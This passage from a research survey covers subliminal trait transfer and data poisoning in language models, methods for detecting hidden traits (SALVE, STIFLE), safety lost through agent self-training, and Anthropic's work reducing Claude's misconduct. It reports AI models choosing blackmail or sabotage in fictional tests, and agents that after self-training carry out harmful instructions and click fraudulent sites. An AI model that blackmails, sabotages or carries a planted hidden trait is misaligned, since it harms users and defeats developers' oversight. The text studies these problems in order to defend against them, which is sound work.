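In these experiments, the trait enters the data as a side effect of which model wrote it. A curator trained towards a goal, however, doesn't need to have the trait itself. In the experiment by Thrush and colleagues, a Llama model's paraphrases put a QR code into the weights of its student, GPT-2, although the two models were unrelated. Choosing a writer from another family therefore doesn't protect against a curator that was trained on the student's results.

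A curator that only selects data can have a similar effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used an existing method to select genuine examples from a human-preference dataset, aiming to pass on a hidden trait. Training on these examples made students more sycophantic or more misaligned, including students from other model families.

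Someone could also plant a trait on purpose to harm whoever trains on the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data can keep its effect after filtering and after another model paraphrases every example. Audits of the trained student model sometimes exposed the attack. A developer who buys or downloads training data therefore needs to know where it came from as well as what it contains.

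### Checking the text

A reader or a keyword filter can find false statements, abuse and open references to a trait, but the owl numbers contain none of these. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the gradients of such data line up with the steering vector used on the curator, and an audit might use this alignment. Some of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced a curator's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

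Hu and colleagues developed a more direct test called SALVE, which looks for the instruction $s$ that makes the data most probable:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big].$$

If a model wrote the data under a hidden instruction and nobody filtered the data, that instruction gives the lowest expected loss. Searching all possible sentences for it is impractical, so SALVE first trains a string of numbers to stand in for the instruction. It then asks the model to put this string into words and builds up the wording that best predicts the data. On four datasets of number lists, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.437 with the recovered instructions and 0.410 with the true ones.

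SALVE also identified the trait in data that had not passed it on to the student. When Hu and colleagues trained such students differently, for example by training only the part of the network that represents input tokens, the trait appeared. A student without the trait is therefore weak evidence that its data are clean, because another student trained on the same data with different settings may acquire it. But SALVE looks for a single instruction in words and may miss all but the strongest effect in a dataset. A pattern in the weights, such as a QR code, may not correspond to any instruction.

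### Checking the reward

Reading the reward can reveal a goal that isn't visible in the text. Anyone who read the code for the QR experiment would find the pattern in the reward, even though they couldn't see it in the paraphrases. But many of the curators in earlier sections learned from a judge's scores, and the code doesn't show what the judge scores highly.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge model can pass a trait to a student model through scores alone. The student, a small model, wrote invented syllables or numbers and trained on them with GRPO. The judge was the student's base model, altered to favor one animal, and it scored the student's text by the probability it assigned to that text. The student received no text written by the judge. To isolate the trait's effect, they compared pairs of runs whose judges favored different animals.

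The student's preference moved towards its judge's animal in 18 of 48 settings. The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's answers did not measurably change. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers also shifted towards the judge's preference in some cases. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family.

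A curator trained on a judge's scores is in the same position as this student, although Kim and Choi did not test one. Their judge also scored texts by probability, which depends directly on fine details of wording. A grade from 1 to 5 carries much less information, so a judge that gives such grades might pass on less.

### Checking the student

Tests of the trained student measure its behaviour directly, but they can miss a trait if they use the wrong questions or setting. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving curator, using Qwen's standard system prompt. At one LoRA rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9%.

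The student may also end up with a trait similar to the curator's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much the probability of 30 candidate answers rose after training. In 75.3% of cases, another answer gained more than the one the curator preferred. For instance, a curator that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

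Inspecting the weights avoids the need to guess. Egan and colleagues have one curator write several datasets for different tasks, then fine-tune the same base model on each. Their method, STIFLE, looks for a change that is nearly the same in every fine-tuned model. Suppose that three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of a trait, and by 9, 3 and 3 in the direction of a useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill hides the trait. The variances are about 0.0067 and 8. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill. With many directions at once, the estimate is

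$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update and $S$ the covariance matrix of the updates.

Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without specifying what to look for. Removing the direction from the student suppressed the preference and hardly affected its performance on the tasks. STIFLE returns a direction even when no trait exists, so someone still has to amplify the direction and see how the model's behaviour changes. STIFLE also needs several varied datasets from the same curator.

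*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained student. The students in the study learned an animal preference from numbers, and when an image generator used one of them to process its prompts, it drew the animal more often. By examining the weights, Amjith and colleagues could name the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the images. Both methods have worked mainly on simple preferences, and it's unclear whether they would find something like a tendency to cheat under particular conditions.

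### Safety behaviour lost through self-training

A model that trains on its own data can also lose a trait that its developers wanted to keep. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such harmful changes *misevolution*. They tested published models trained on their own puzzles with Absolute Zero, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks it had generated. All of them were less safe after self-training. When the researchers ran Absolute Zero on a model themselves for 200 steps, testing it every ten steps, its safety declined gradually.

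They found the same problem in an agent that operates a computer and chooses its own practice tasks. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The rewards can explain this without any hidden signal, because the agent was rewarded for completing tasks and refusing a request doesn't complete one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, cites evidence that safety training depends on a small set of directions in the weights, which further training can easily disturb.

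Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it added summaries of its past work to its prompt, with no change to its weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss of safety in agents whose stored experience came entirely from harmless tasks, and further experience did not reverse it.

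*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, criticizes the earlier tests for comparing agents before and after self-evolution without showing that it caused each failure. It addresses this problem only for agents whose weights stay fixed. For agents whose weights are updated, a useful control would be the same amount of training on tasks written by people. That training may also erode safety if nothing in the reward protects it. A reward can protect safety, as Self-Improving Pretraining showed when its safety judge raised the student's safety scores.

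### Generated data that improved conduct

Machine-written data can also improve a model's behaviour in situations far from the training examples. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where this would serve their goals. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first had Claude write about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas and kept those in which it behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

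They then generated the responses with an extra instruction to encourage ethical reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of this data. But training on dilemmas so similar to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

A different dataset worked better. In it, the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect on the test as the 85 million, and the student trained on them also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. The crucial step was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

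In further experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and generated documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the tests. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that the method would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

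The curator was prompted and had no training on the student's results. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. Checking the writer's behaviour is one of the few precautions that don't depend on finding a trait in the text.

The procedure also has the same form as the owl experiment, in which a model writes under an instruction and a copy trains on the result without that instruction. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explicit reasoning in the responses, which anyone can read. Some of the improvement could also have passed through the wording, as the love of dolphins did. Having a model from another family write responses with the same reasoning would help to separate these two explanations.
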